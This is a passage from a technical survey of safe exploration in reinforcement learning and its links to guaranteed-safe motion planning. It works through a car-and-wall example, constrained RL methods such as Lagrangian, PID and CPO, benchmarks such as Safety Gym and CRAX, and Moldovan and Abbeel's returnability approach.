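# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning and Its Relation to Guaranteed-Safe Motion Planning

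## Learning by trial and error, and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by acting, observing the results and collecting a numerical reward. Safe exploration is the part of the field that tries to limit the harm caused by this trial and error. Guaranteed-safe motion planning comes from robotics and control theory. A planner uses a mathematical model to work out a robot's movements in advance, and the robot carries out only movements that provably avoid collision as long as the model's errors stay within stated limits. The two fields often deal with the same machines, such as cars, drones and robot arms, and both have to account for the fact that a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens.

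### Acting without knowing the result

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in a state s. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The agent chooses an action a, which for the car is how hard to brake or accelerate. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a) is a number that rates the step, for instance by metres of progress. A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

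"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include speed, because what happens next to a car 8 m from the wall depends heavily on whether it is moving at walking pace or at 10 m/s.

If the agent knew P and r from the start, it could compute the best policy without trying anything. In reinforcement learning, P is unknown, so the agent must estimate the effects of its actions from experience, which covers only the actions it has taken. An agent that always repeats its best action so far may never find a better one, so it has to explore. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability ε. Another, R-max, treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it gave the highest possible reward. Neither rule steers the agent away from danger. Adding a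 large penalty for crashing to the reward does not help prevent the first crash, because an agent without a model learns about the penalty by crashing.

Much of the classical theory avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that from any state, a suitable policy eventually reaches any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption fails in many applications because an agent cannot recover on its own from a catastrophic action. Ordinary actions can be dangerous too, not just deliberate experiments. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that is uncertain about the dynamics is uncertain about the consequences of every action, so all of its interaction with the world is exploratory.

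As early as 1993, Singh, Barto and colleagues addressed this concern in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*. They used domain knowledge to design a set of actions from which the agent could build few unacceptable policies, accepting that the result might be suboptimal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues named safe exploration as an AI safety problem, arguing that engineers cannot hard-code a defence against every catastrophe once agents work in complex domains.

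### The car and the wall

Any account of safety has to begin with the states that must not occur. These form the failure set. For the car, take the failure set to be every state with d < 0, meaning that the car has run into the wall. (A car that comes to rest with its bumper exactly at the wall counts as safe, which keeps the formulas tidy.)

A safety rule that checks only one step ahead, forbidding any action whose next state lies in the failure set, can act too late to prevent a crash. Suppose that the car cannot steer, its brakes slow it by at most 5 m/s², and the check runs ten times a second. At 10 m/s the car covers 1 m between checks, so the rule does not force it to brake until it is less than 1 m from the wall. The car then hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s, even though the rule worked as designed.

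The stopping distance shows what went wrong. A car that brakes at a constant 5 m/s² from speed v stops in v/5 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/10 metres. That is 10 m from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. A car moving at 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing, and any choice other than braking at 5 m/s² the whole way would make the impact faster. Braking over x metres reduces the square of the speed by 10x, which leaves 100 − 80 = 20 at the wall, so the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s, roughly 1.1 seconds after it starts braking.

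So the states of a car moving towards the wall fall into three groups:

- the failure set, d < 0;
- inevitable collision states, 0 ≤ d < v²/10, which are not yet collisions but from which every available action leads to one;
- recoverable states, d ≥ v²/10, from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids the failure set forever.

The terminology varies by field. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term in its title and applied it to both fixed and moving obstacles. In reinforcement learning, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses "irrecoverable" for the same kind of state, and *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses "viable" for a state from which at least one policy stays safe forever. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) divides the whole state space into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe states, as above, but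 its example uses a car and a kerb instead of the wall.

The middle group grows quickly with speed. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle 2 m from a wall at 100 km/h. With the brakes assumed here, it would need about 77 m to stop, and full braking over the last 2 m would slow it by little more than 1 km/h. Motion in two dimensions is more complicated, because a robot can swerve round a small obstacle that it could not stop for. LaValle also describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. If no manoeuvre can get it out, every state inside the cave is an inevitable collision state, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid entering the cave.

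How far ahead an agent must look to notice that it is about to enter such a region depends on how soon failure follows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that, once a state is irrecoverable, the agent will fail within some fixed number of steps whatever it does. The car satisfies this assumption. Full braking delays the impact longest, and a doomed car hits the wall before the v/5 seconds it would need to stop. At speeds up to 10 m/s, every doomed car therefore crashes within 2 seconds, and a planner with an accurate model that examines all plans over the next 2 seconds will detect the coming crash. The aeroplane, however, might fly through the corridors for a long time before it runs out of room, so a short look-ahead would not detect the problem.

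### A set the agent can always stay inside

The other way to deal with the problem, besides looking ahead, is to find a region that the agent never has to leave. A set of non-failure states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, the agent has some action that keeps it in the set. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) treat invariance as the central notion of safety because meeting the constraints at one instant does not ensure meeting them later.

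The recoverable states of the car form such a set. If a car on the edge of the set, where d = v²/10, brakes fully, its distance d to the wall shrinks at rate v. Its stopping distance v²/10 also shrinks at rate v, since the speed falls by 5 m/s every second. The two distances therefore stay equal, and the car stays on the edge of the set until it stops at the wall.

Smaller controlled-invariant sets also exist. The condition d ≥ v²/4 describes one for a driver who never wants to brake harder than 2 m/s², and it requires 25 m at 10 m/s. The stationary states alone form another, but a car kept in that set never moves. The largest controlled-invariant safe set is exactly the set of recoverable states. If a state is recoverable, some sequence of actions avoids failure forever, and each later state along that sequence is also recoverable because the rest of the sequence still works from there.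 So the recoverable states are controlled-invariant. Conversely, an agent in any controlled-invariant safe set can stay in it forever, so every state in that set is recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the largest set by its mathematical name, the viability kernel.

This set shows where a learner can experiment safely. At 10 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the car can coast, brake gently or accelerate for a moment, and still stop in time by braking fully afterwards. At 10 m/s and exactly 10 m, its only safe action is full braking. If an epsilon-greedy agent picks "coast" there for a tenth of a second, the car will be 9 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s, and it will hit the wall at about 3.2 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

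The largest invariant set is easy to write down for a car on a line but very hard to compute for most robots. LaValle saw no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state lies in the region of inevitable collision. Numerical methods can now do this for small models, but one solution still takes seconds to minutes for a robot with only a few state variables, according to Derajić (2026) in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. That is too slow to repeat whenever a new obstacle comes into view. Many practical methods therefore use a smaller invariant set inside the largest one, or an approximation to it. The smaller set restricts movement somewhat but is still safe, while an approximation can include unsafe states.

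### How strong a guarantee

So far we have assumed that the car's brakes always deliver exactly 5 m/s². Real brakes vary, and once chance or error enters, "safe" can mean several things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety: constraints that a method only encourages, constraints that hold with a set probability, and constraints that always hold. The division below is close to that one, with the expected-cost form representing the weakest level.

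| Guarantee | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ budget, where c is a cost for unsafe steps | Violations in any run, so long as the average stays within the budget |
| High-probability | P(no state of the run lies in the failure set) ≥ 1 − δ | A violation in up to a fraction δ of runs |
| Worst-case | No state lies in the failure set, for any disturbance within stated bounds | A violation when a disturbance exceeds the bounds |

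Maximizing reward under the first condition gives a constrained Markov decision process. The condition is weaker than it may look. Suppose the failure set is the wrong side of a lane marking, and the budget is an average of one unsafe step per run. One policy crosses the line for one step in every run. Another stays in lane in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps on the wrong side in the other one. Both meet the budget, but the probability of a violation in a given run is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second.

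The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 therefore ensures a violation probability of at most 1%, but the converse does not hold in general. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace the probability constraint with a constraint on the expected number, which is easier to handle but more cautious. If the first violation ends the run, as a crash usually does, the number of unsafe steps is either 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of a violation.

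Brunke and colleagues state the probability in their middle level for each time step separately, whereas the condition in the table covers the whole run. Even if each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one violation.

A worst-case guarantee requires bounds but no probabilities. If the car's brakes always deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the safe distance has to use the lower figure, which gives v²/8, or 12.5 m at 10 m/s. The same distance, with identical driving, could instead carry a high-probability guarantee if the brakes exceeded 4 m/s² on 99 days out of 100. If ice cuts the braking to 3 m/s², a car that starts braking 12.5 m from the wall hits it at 5 m/s. This doesn't contradict the worst-case guarantee, which assumes braking of at least 4 m/s². Wachi and colleagues note that stricter formulations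 of safety also usually bring lower reward.

### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. Safety of the finished policy means that the car stops in time once training is over, while safety during learning means that it stops in time on every training trial. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note at the start of *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning guarantees neither.

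Many methods called "safe" aim only for a policy that is safe once training ends. In the table of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, DOPE is the only online method for expected cumulative cost with a safety guarantee during training. Of the eight methods they list for a fixed limit that must hold at every step, seven have such a guarantee. This is partly because a limit on total cost over a run can still be met after some early mistakes, while a limit on every step leaves no room for them.

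Whether the gap matters depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, a crash wastes some computing time. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, does not act during training and so cannot crash. On real hardware, a failed trial can damage the robot, and Brunke and colleagues give such costly damage as a reason to want safety during learning too. Relying on simulation alone is a problem because a car's simulated brakes do not behave exactly like its real ones.

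Guarantees during learning can also combine two probabilities. The method of Mestres and colleagues accepts constraints such as "collide in at most 5% of runs" and updates the policy from sampled runs. Under the assumptions of their theorem, starting from a safe policy, the constraint value stays within a computable margin of its limit across K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the risk accepted at each update. With δ̄ = 0.0001 and 1,000 updates, the probability is at least 90% that every policy along the way nearly meets the constraint. Because the constraint itself allows some collisions, this guarantee is much weaker than one that the robot will not crash while it learns.

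### What may be unknown

Calling an environment "unknown" runs together at least three kinds of ignorance, and they call for different remedies.

The robot's dynamics may be unknown. For example, the car's designer may not know whether the brakes give 5 m/s² or 3 m/s², and at 10 m/s the difference moves the point of no return from 10 m to nearly 17 m. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as a known nominal model plus an unknown part to be learned from data. This uncertainty is often easy to reduce, because a driver can test the brakes on an empty road.

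The map may be unknown even when the car's braking is well understood. Sensors detect obstacles only within their view. If fog hides everything more than 30 m away, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² must stay below about 17 m/s to be able to stop for a stationary obstacle that appears at the edge of sight.

The constraint itself may be unknown. Suppose that the car carries a fragile load that breaks if the braking exceeds some unknown threshold. Even with a perfect map and a perfect model of the brakes, the learner would not know the boundary of the failure set. Finding that boundary is difficult because the most informative trials may be the ones closest to failure. Schoellig and colleagues add that the objective may be unknown as well, though an error in the objective alone reduces performance without changing the constraints.

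Constrained reinforcement learning and safe exploration start from data. The agent may know little at first, and the methods are meant to limit harm while it learns. Guaranteed-safe motion planning starts from a model with bounded error, uses it to compute the reachable set (everywhere the robot could end up), and lets the robot move only while it has a fallback, such as braking to a stop.

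## Constrained reinforcement learning: keeping expected harm within a budget

Constrained reinforcement learning works with the weakest of the three guarantees, the one on expected cost. In exchange it needs very little: the agent has no model of the world, only a signal that registers harm when it happens. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference. A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d to the ordinary decision process, and the agent looks for a policy π that solves

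maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that linear programming can find the best policy for a process with finitely many states and a known model. A robot with continuous positions and speeds and no model must instead estimate J_r and J_c from sampled runs and improve its policy, usually a neural network, in small steps.

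In the earlier example of the car and the wall, we can assign a cost of 1 to a crash, which ends the run, and no cost to anything else. If we ignore the discount factor, J_c is then the probability of a crash, and d = 0.01 means at most one crash in 100 runs on average.

The obvious alternative to a budget is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every crash and run an ordinary learning algorithm, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised reward and incurred huge costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the problem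 is general, because a designer who knows how much harm is acceptable still can't work out the matching penalty before running the algorithm.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods let the algorithm find the penalty. They combine reward and constraint in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the current price of a unit of cost. The policy tries to make L large, and the multiplier moves to make it small. If the policy exceeds its budget, J_c − d is positive and raising λ can push L down without limit. If the policy is within budget, the lowest value of L comes from λ = 0, which leaves just the reward. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the best policy that respects the budget.

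In practice the algorithm alternates between the two. It improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward, then measures J_c and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. Suppose that d = 0.01, that the car crashed in 5 of its last 100 runs, so J_c = 0.05, and that η = 10. The multiplier then rises by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. If the next 100 runs are free of crashes, it falls by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. With a budget this small the price can jump up quickly but can only come down slowly, since J_c is never below zero.

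The weakness of this rule is its timing. The multiplier is a running total of past excess, so it keeps rising for as long as the cost is over budget, even when the cost is already coming down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, a standard technique in engineering that reacts only to accumulated error. The table shows what happens to the price over four updates, starting from zero. The last column adds a term proportional to the present excess. (The costs are the same for both columns, to keep the comparison simple. In a real run they would respond to the price.)

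| Measured cost J_c | λ, running total only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the multiplier depends only on the running total, it peaks when the cost has already returned to the budget. The policy keeps getting more cautious while the multiplier slowly falls, until it is too low to deter risky driving. Cost and multiplier then oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke and colleagues observed such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in most of the simulated tasks they tried. Convergence proofs don't rule this out. They typically assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can exceed the budget for a long time.

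Their remedy is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ ← max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_c,previous)).

Here I is the running total of excess, held at zero or above, and the three constants set the strength of each term. The proportional term makes the price respond immediately and fall as the cost falls, as in the table. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. If the crash rate rises from 0.002 to 0.008, the running total stays at zero because 0.008 is within budget. With K_P = 10 and K_D = 20, the derivative term adds 0.12 and the proportional term subtracts 0.02, so the price is 0.10. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost stays at the limit, and without a price the policy would drift over the limit again.

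Raising the step size of the original rule also removes the oscillations, but Stooke and colleagues found that it lowers the reward because the penalty jumps between extremes and interrupts learning. Proportional control damped the swings while keeping rewards high over a wide range of settings. In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. However, none of these changes bounds violations, and the size of the improvement depends on tuning.

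### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy during training within the harm budget, not only the final one. At each update, it recalculates from scratch how heavily to penalize expected harm, using three ingredients.

The first is a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move in one update. CPO measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities, and keeps the average divergence over visited states below a small number δ.

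CPO also needs to predict the cost of a policy that the robot has never run, using data collected with the old policy. For each action in those data, it estimates the cost advantage, which is how much more future cost the action leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour in that state. Averaging these advantages, weighted by the new policy's action probabilities, gives a predicted change in J_c. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that such a prediction has the right value and slope at the old policy, so it is accurate for small enough steps.

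With thousands of network parameters, even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly, so CPO replaces the prediction with a straight line. Writing x for the change in parameters, it solves

maximise g·x subject to (J_c − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where g and b are the slopes of reward and cost, and H describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change. If the car crashes with probability 0.008, the step may raise the predicted probability by at most 0.002. If it crashes with probability 0.05, the step has to lower the prediction by 0.04.

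When no step inside the trust region can keep the predicted cost within the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step to the edge of the trust region, in the direction that reduces the predicted cost fastest. After a normal or recovery step, it checks the sampled estimates of the constraints and shortens the step if necessary.

This procedure can still exceed the budget, because the new policy visits different states from the old one. Suppose the old policy always drove slowly. Its data show that a little more acceleration is harmless at low speed. A new policy that accelerates a little more in every state will reach higher speeds, where the old policy collected few data, and may find itself too close to the wall to stop. The trust region keeps this effect small without removing it. Achiam and colleagues prove that, for the update before the straight-line approximation,

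J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term equals 1,400 times ε. For the car, the bound becomes useless once ε exceeds about 0.0007, because it then allows a crash probability of 1. To keep the crash probability below 0.02, ε would have to be about 0.000007 or less. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that satisfies the constraint exactly in theory, but its steps are likely to be too small for practical use. The theorem also does not account for sampling error, which every real run has.

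The CPO experiments added a safety margin by including in the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. CPO then kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within budget but spiked above it during training. One spike came after the four-legged robot learned to run, around iteration 350, because the penalty that had kept the policy within the constraint was now too low.

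### What the budget allows

An agent can satisfy the constraint and still cause harm. If it runs 10,000 training episodes, each with a policy whose crash probability is exactly 0.01, it can expect about 100 crashes without violating the constraint. This is true even when the guarantee covers learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects for execution meets the expected-cost limit, but states that an individual run can still exceed it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also stays within a CMDP budget throughout learning.

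An average can also hide a few very bad runs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that drives to goals past hazards. With CPO, the mean cost was 16.75, but 10% of runs had a cost of 53 or more, and 1% had a cost of 73 or more. PID-Lagrangian control had a lower mean of 13.72, but 1% of its runs had a cost of 83 or more.

A constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) addresses this by limiting the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. The two lane-crossing policies described earlier both average one unsafe step per run. Over the worst 1% of runs, however, the average is 1 for the policy that crosses briefly every time and 100 for the one that crosses rarely but for long, so a CVaR limit of 1 at α = 1% rules out the second policy.

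If the car crashes in a proportion p of runs, and p is below α, the worst fraction α of runs includes every crash and has an average cost of p/α. Requiring the worst 5% of runs to have an average cost of at most 0.01 therefore means p ≤ 0.0005, or at most one crash in 2,000 runs. That would cut the expected number of crashes over 10,000 episodes from 100 to 5. *TRC* (2023) combines a limit of this kind with a trust region like CPO's. In the *Saute RL* experiment, a CVaR-based Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 1.02, but the worst 1% of its runs cost 39 or more.

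*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) instead limits the cost at each step, so excess cost at one step can't be offset by lower cost at another. A driver who takes one big gamble and is careful for the rest of the trip might satisfy a total budget but would break such a limit. How much stricter this is than a total budget depends on the limit. An expected cost of 0.01 at each of 100 steps still adds up to an average of one unsafe step per run. The method also allows violations while the agent explores, and is designed to make their total grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

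### Why not set the budget to zero?

Since costs are never negative, a policy can meet an expected-cost budget of zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected cost from an individual state is zero if and only if the policy guarantees safety from that state on.

A budget of zero is the right requirement for collisions, but the methods above are badly suited to it. With d = 0, the multiplier update becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_c, so λ can never decrease. Every crash early in training permanently raises the penalty, however well the car drives later. If gusts of wind or sensor noise can always cause a crash with some tiny probability, no policy satisfies the constraint. CPO's bound also still has its positive extra term, so it doesn't guarantee zero expected harm.

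Sampled costs can't confirm that a policy's expected cost is zero, either. Suppose the car completes 10,000 runs without a crash. A policy with a crash probability of 0.0003 would do the same about 5% of the time, so the data rule out much higher probabilities with reasonable confidence but can't rule out a small one. The measured cost also doesn't show how close the car came to crashing. Stopping one centimetre from the wall and stopping ten metres away both have a cost of zero. To tell them apart, a designer has to add something to the crash signal, such as a cost for coming close to the wall, a model of the brakes or a learned prediction of future crashes.

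### Counting violations during training

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019) to measure whether agents respect constraints while they learn. Its 18 constrained tasks use a simulated point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving objects, whose positions change at random between episodes. Each unsafe step normally adds 1 to the episode's cost. Ray and colleagues limited this cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode and trained the point robot and the car for 10 million steps each, so a training run that always met the limit could still contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

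Ray and colleagues compared constrained methods with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs. The figures below are averages over all 18 tasks, with PPO set to 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy exceeded the limit, and "cost rate" counts every unsafe step throughout training.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost at end | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
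| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| Trust region with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit and gave up most of the reward. CPO kept more of the reward largely by breaking the constraint, which contradicts the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors on harder tasks. Their version of CPO also omitted the learned safety margin, so it was not quite the same method. The comparison used only three random seeds per task, but the gap between CPO and the others is too wide for seed variation alone to explain.

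*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, speed limits and camera-based tasks. On six tasks with a speed limit, PPO with a multiplier cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with plain PPO. Navigation among randomly placed obstacles was harder. In the 20 navigation tasks reported, average cost exceeded the limit in 6 for PPO with a multiplier, 11 for the PID version and 12 for CPO. During training, however, PPO with the simple multiplier fluctuated more widely than CPO and entered the most unsafe range more often than the PID version. A smoother training run evidently doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be within budget.

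These rankings depend on how harm is measured. The cost rate counts all harm, even harm within the budget. This makes sense if every unsafe step does damage, but a long safe period can offset a dangerous start. The same can happen when measuring only harm above the budget. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) sums cost minus budget over all training episodes before replacing a negative total with zero. With a budget of 0.01, a learner that alternates between crash probabilities of 0 and 0.02 gets a perfect score, because the episodes below the budget cancel those above it.

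*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) counts only harm above the budget, so good episodes can't offset bad ones. In its simulated quadrotor test, a standard Lagrangian method performed better early in training because it was exceeding the budget. By the end, the new method had a smaller total violation and a smaller total performance loss (57 against 94).

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs its simulations on graphics processors, which makes long, repeated training runs practical. It has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, again with a cost limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven cost-aware methods for 500 million steps each, usually with ten seeds. For four of the methods, on the easiest level, they also measured how far the policies exceeded the limit on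 average during training, as a fraction of the limit. A score of 0.5 means an average excess of 12.5.

On a task where a humanoid robot must walk below a speed limit, all four methods ended within budget, but three exceeded it during training. The fourth, a trust-region method called FOCOPS, barely learned to walk. P3O, which raises its penalty when the policy violates the constraint, exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average. Across the benchmark, it gained reward the most efficiently of the four and also had the largest violations on every task except one. The PID multiplier overshot less than the simple multiplier wherever either exceeded the budget, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for it.

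The CRAX measure comes from testing the policy at intervals, whereas the cost rate of Ray and colleagues is based on what the agent did while collecting data. The two can differ because a learner often adds random variation to its actions to explore. For a physical robot, the cost rate is the measure that corresponds to damage.

Much of the harm comes from how these methods learn. In two of the CRAX navigation tasks, all four methods clearly exceeded the limit, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Ray and colleagues had similarly concluded that learners with no model and no memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. To avoid this, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a cautious guide policy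 in a controlled setting where violations were acceptable, then used it to supervise a new learner on the real task. This almost eliminated violations on the real task, provided that the controlled setting captured everything relevant to safety.

### Where a budget makes sense

The main attraction of constrained reinforcement learning is that the designer doesn't need a model of how the robot moves. The same multiplier update works for a point robot and a humanoid because it uses only measured costs. Achiam and colleagues trained a humanoid with 102 state variables this way, and the humanoid in CRAX has 376 inputs. Methods that compute a controlled-invariant set from a model have difficulty with far fewer variables. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) finds that even research on mathematical safety certificates has moved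 decisively towards model-free learning since 2017.

The approach can also take camera images as input, since a neural network can turn pixels into actions without anyone specifying where the obstacles are. Results so far are modest. In CRAX, learning from images lowered reward and made the cost limit harder to meet, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful from images. Unconstrained PPO also failed on those five, so the constraint was not the only difficulty.

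Budgets suit harms that come in degrees or that an operator can accept now and then. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's parts as an example. A warehouse operator may accept a certain amount of gear wear per month, with little concern for whether it comes from one rough day or thirty ordinary ones. The operator can also change the limit and see how it affects reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that, for PPO with a multiplier, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

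Keeping the cost separate from the reward could also let a designer reuse the cost function when the task changes. Ray and colleagues point out that a rule such as "do not strike a person" applies whatever the robot is building. But a positive budget suits such a rule poorly. Ganai and colleagues consider a cost budget insufficient for hard constraints such as collision avoidance, where the aim is to find a policy with no violations whenever one exists.

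## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

Another family of methods starts the agent in a small region that the designer knows to be safe, so that it doesn't have to learn about harm by causing it. The agent expands this region only when data from inside it show that the adjacent area is also safe. People often learn this way. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a novice helicopter pilot who lifts just off the ground and lands again, staying low enough to land safely even if the engine were shut off.

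### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to go home. Their agent does not know the transition model, but it has a belief, meaning a probability for each model that might be true. It leaves its home state, and at some random moment its operator recalls it. A policy is safe at level p if some return policy would then get the agent home with probability at least p. (They write δ for this level, but most later papers use δ for the probability of failure.)

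Requiring that the agent be able to return home rules out crashes, since a crashed helicopter cannot return. It also rules out getting stuck unharmed at the bottom of a crater, even though a rover could stay there forever without entering the failure set. Returnability is therefore stricter than recoverability, provided that home is safe. It also restores the ergodicity that classical exploration methods assume, at least with high probability and in the part of the world that the agent visits.

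The return policy has to work even though the agent doesn't know which model is true. Suppose one of two tunnels leads out of a canyon, the other is a trap, and the agent can't tell them apart. A way out certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Averaging the possible models into one doesn't work either. Suppose the agent can drop down a ledge, and there is an 80% chance that the ledge is low enough to climb back up. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb has an 80% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets home. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or none does, so the agent's chance of getting home is 80% no matter how often it tries.

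Deciding exactly whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false values so that every clause in a list has at least one of its three conditions met. They turn the clauses into a row of gates between the agent and its home. Each gate has three doors, one for each condition, and a door opens only if its condition holds. The agent considers every combination of values equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if at least one combination opens a door in every gate. Such a combination is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

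Their algorithm therefore computes a lower bound on the return probability by using the averaged model and subtracting a penalty for each uncertain step. For the ledge, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the averaged model expects 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.4 and the bound is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This bound is safe but cautious, since it allows for a failure probability of 0.4 when the true one is 0.2. The agent first finds the best return policy under these penalties. It then solves a constrained Markov decision process, maximising a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places while keeping the bound at or above p. It repeats both calculations after every step, because each observation changes the belief.

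In the grid-world experiments, every square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of the squares around it. An explorer based on R-max, which treats the unknown as rewarding, dropped into places it could not leave. The safe explorer avoided one such drop at first, then made it after seeing enough of the map to find a way back. In randomly generated grids, adding the safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered, because an agent that gets trapped can explore little more.

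Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, using real terrain data. The table gives the drop in entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the terrain's height.

| Required return probability | Drop in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Lowering the required probability of return from 0.98 to 0.70 gave almost five times as much information, but allowed up to a 30% chance that the rover couldn't get back. Guaranteeing return was impossible on this terrain.

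### Predicting safety from a distance

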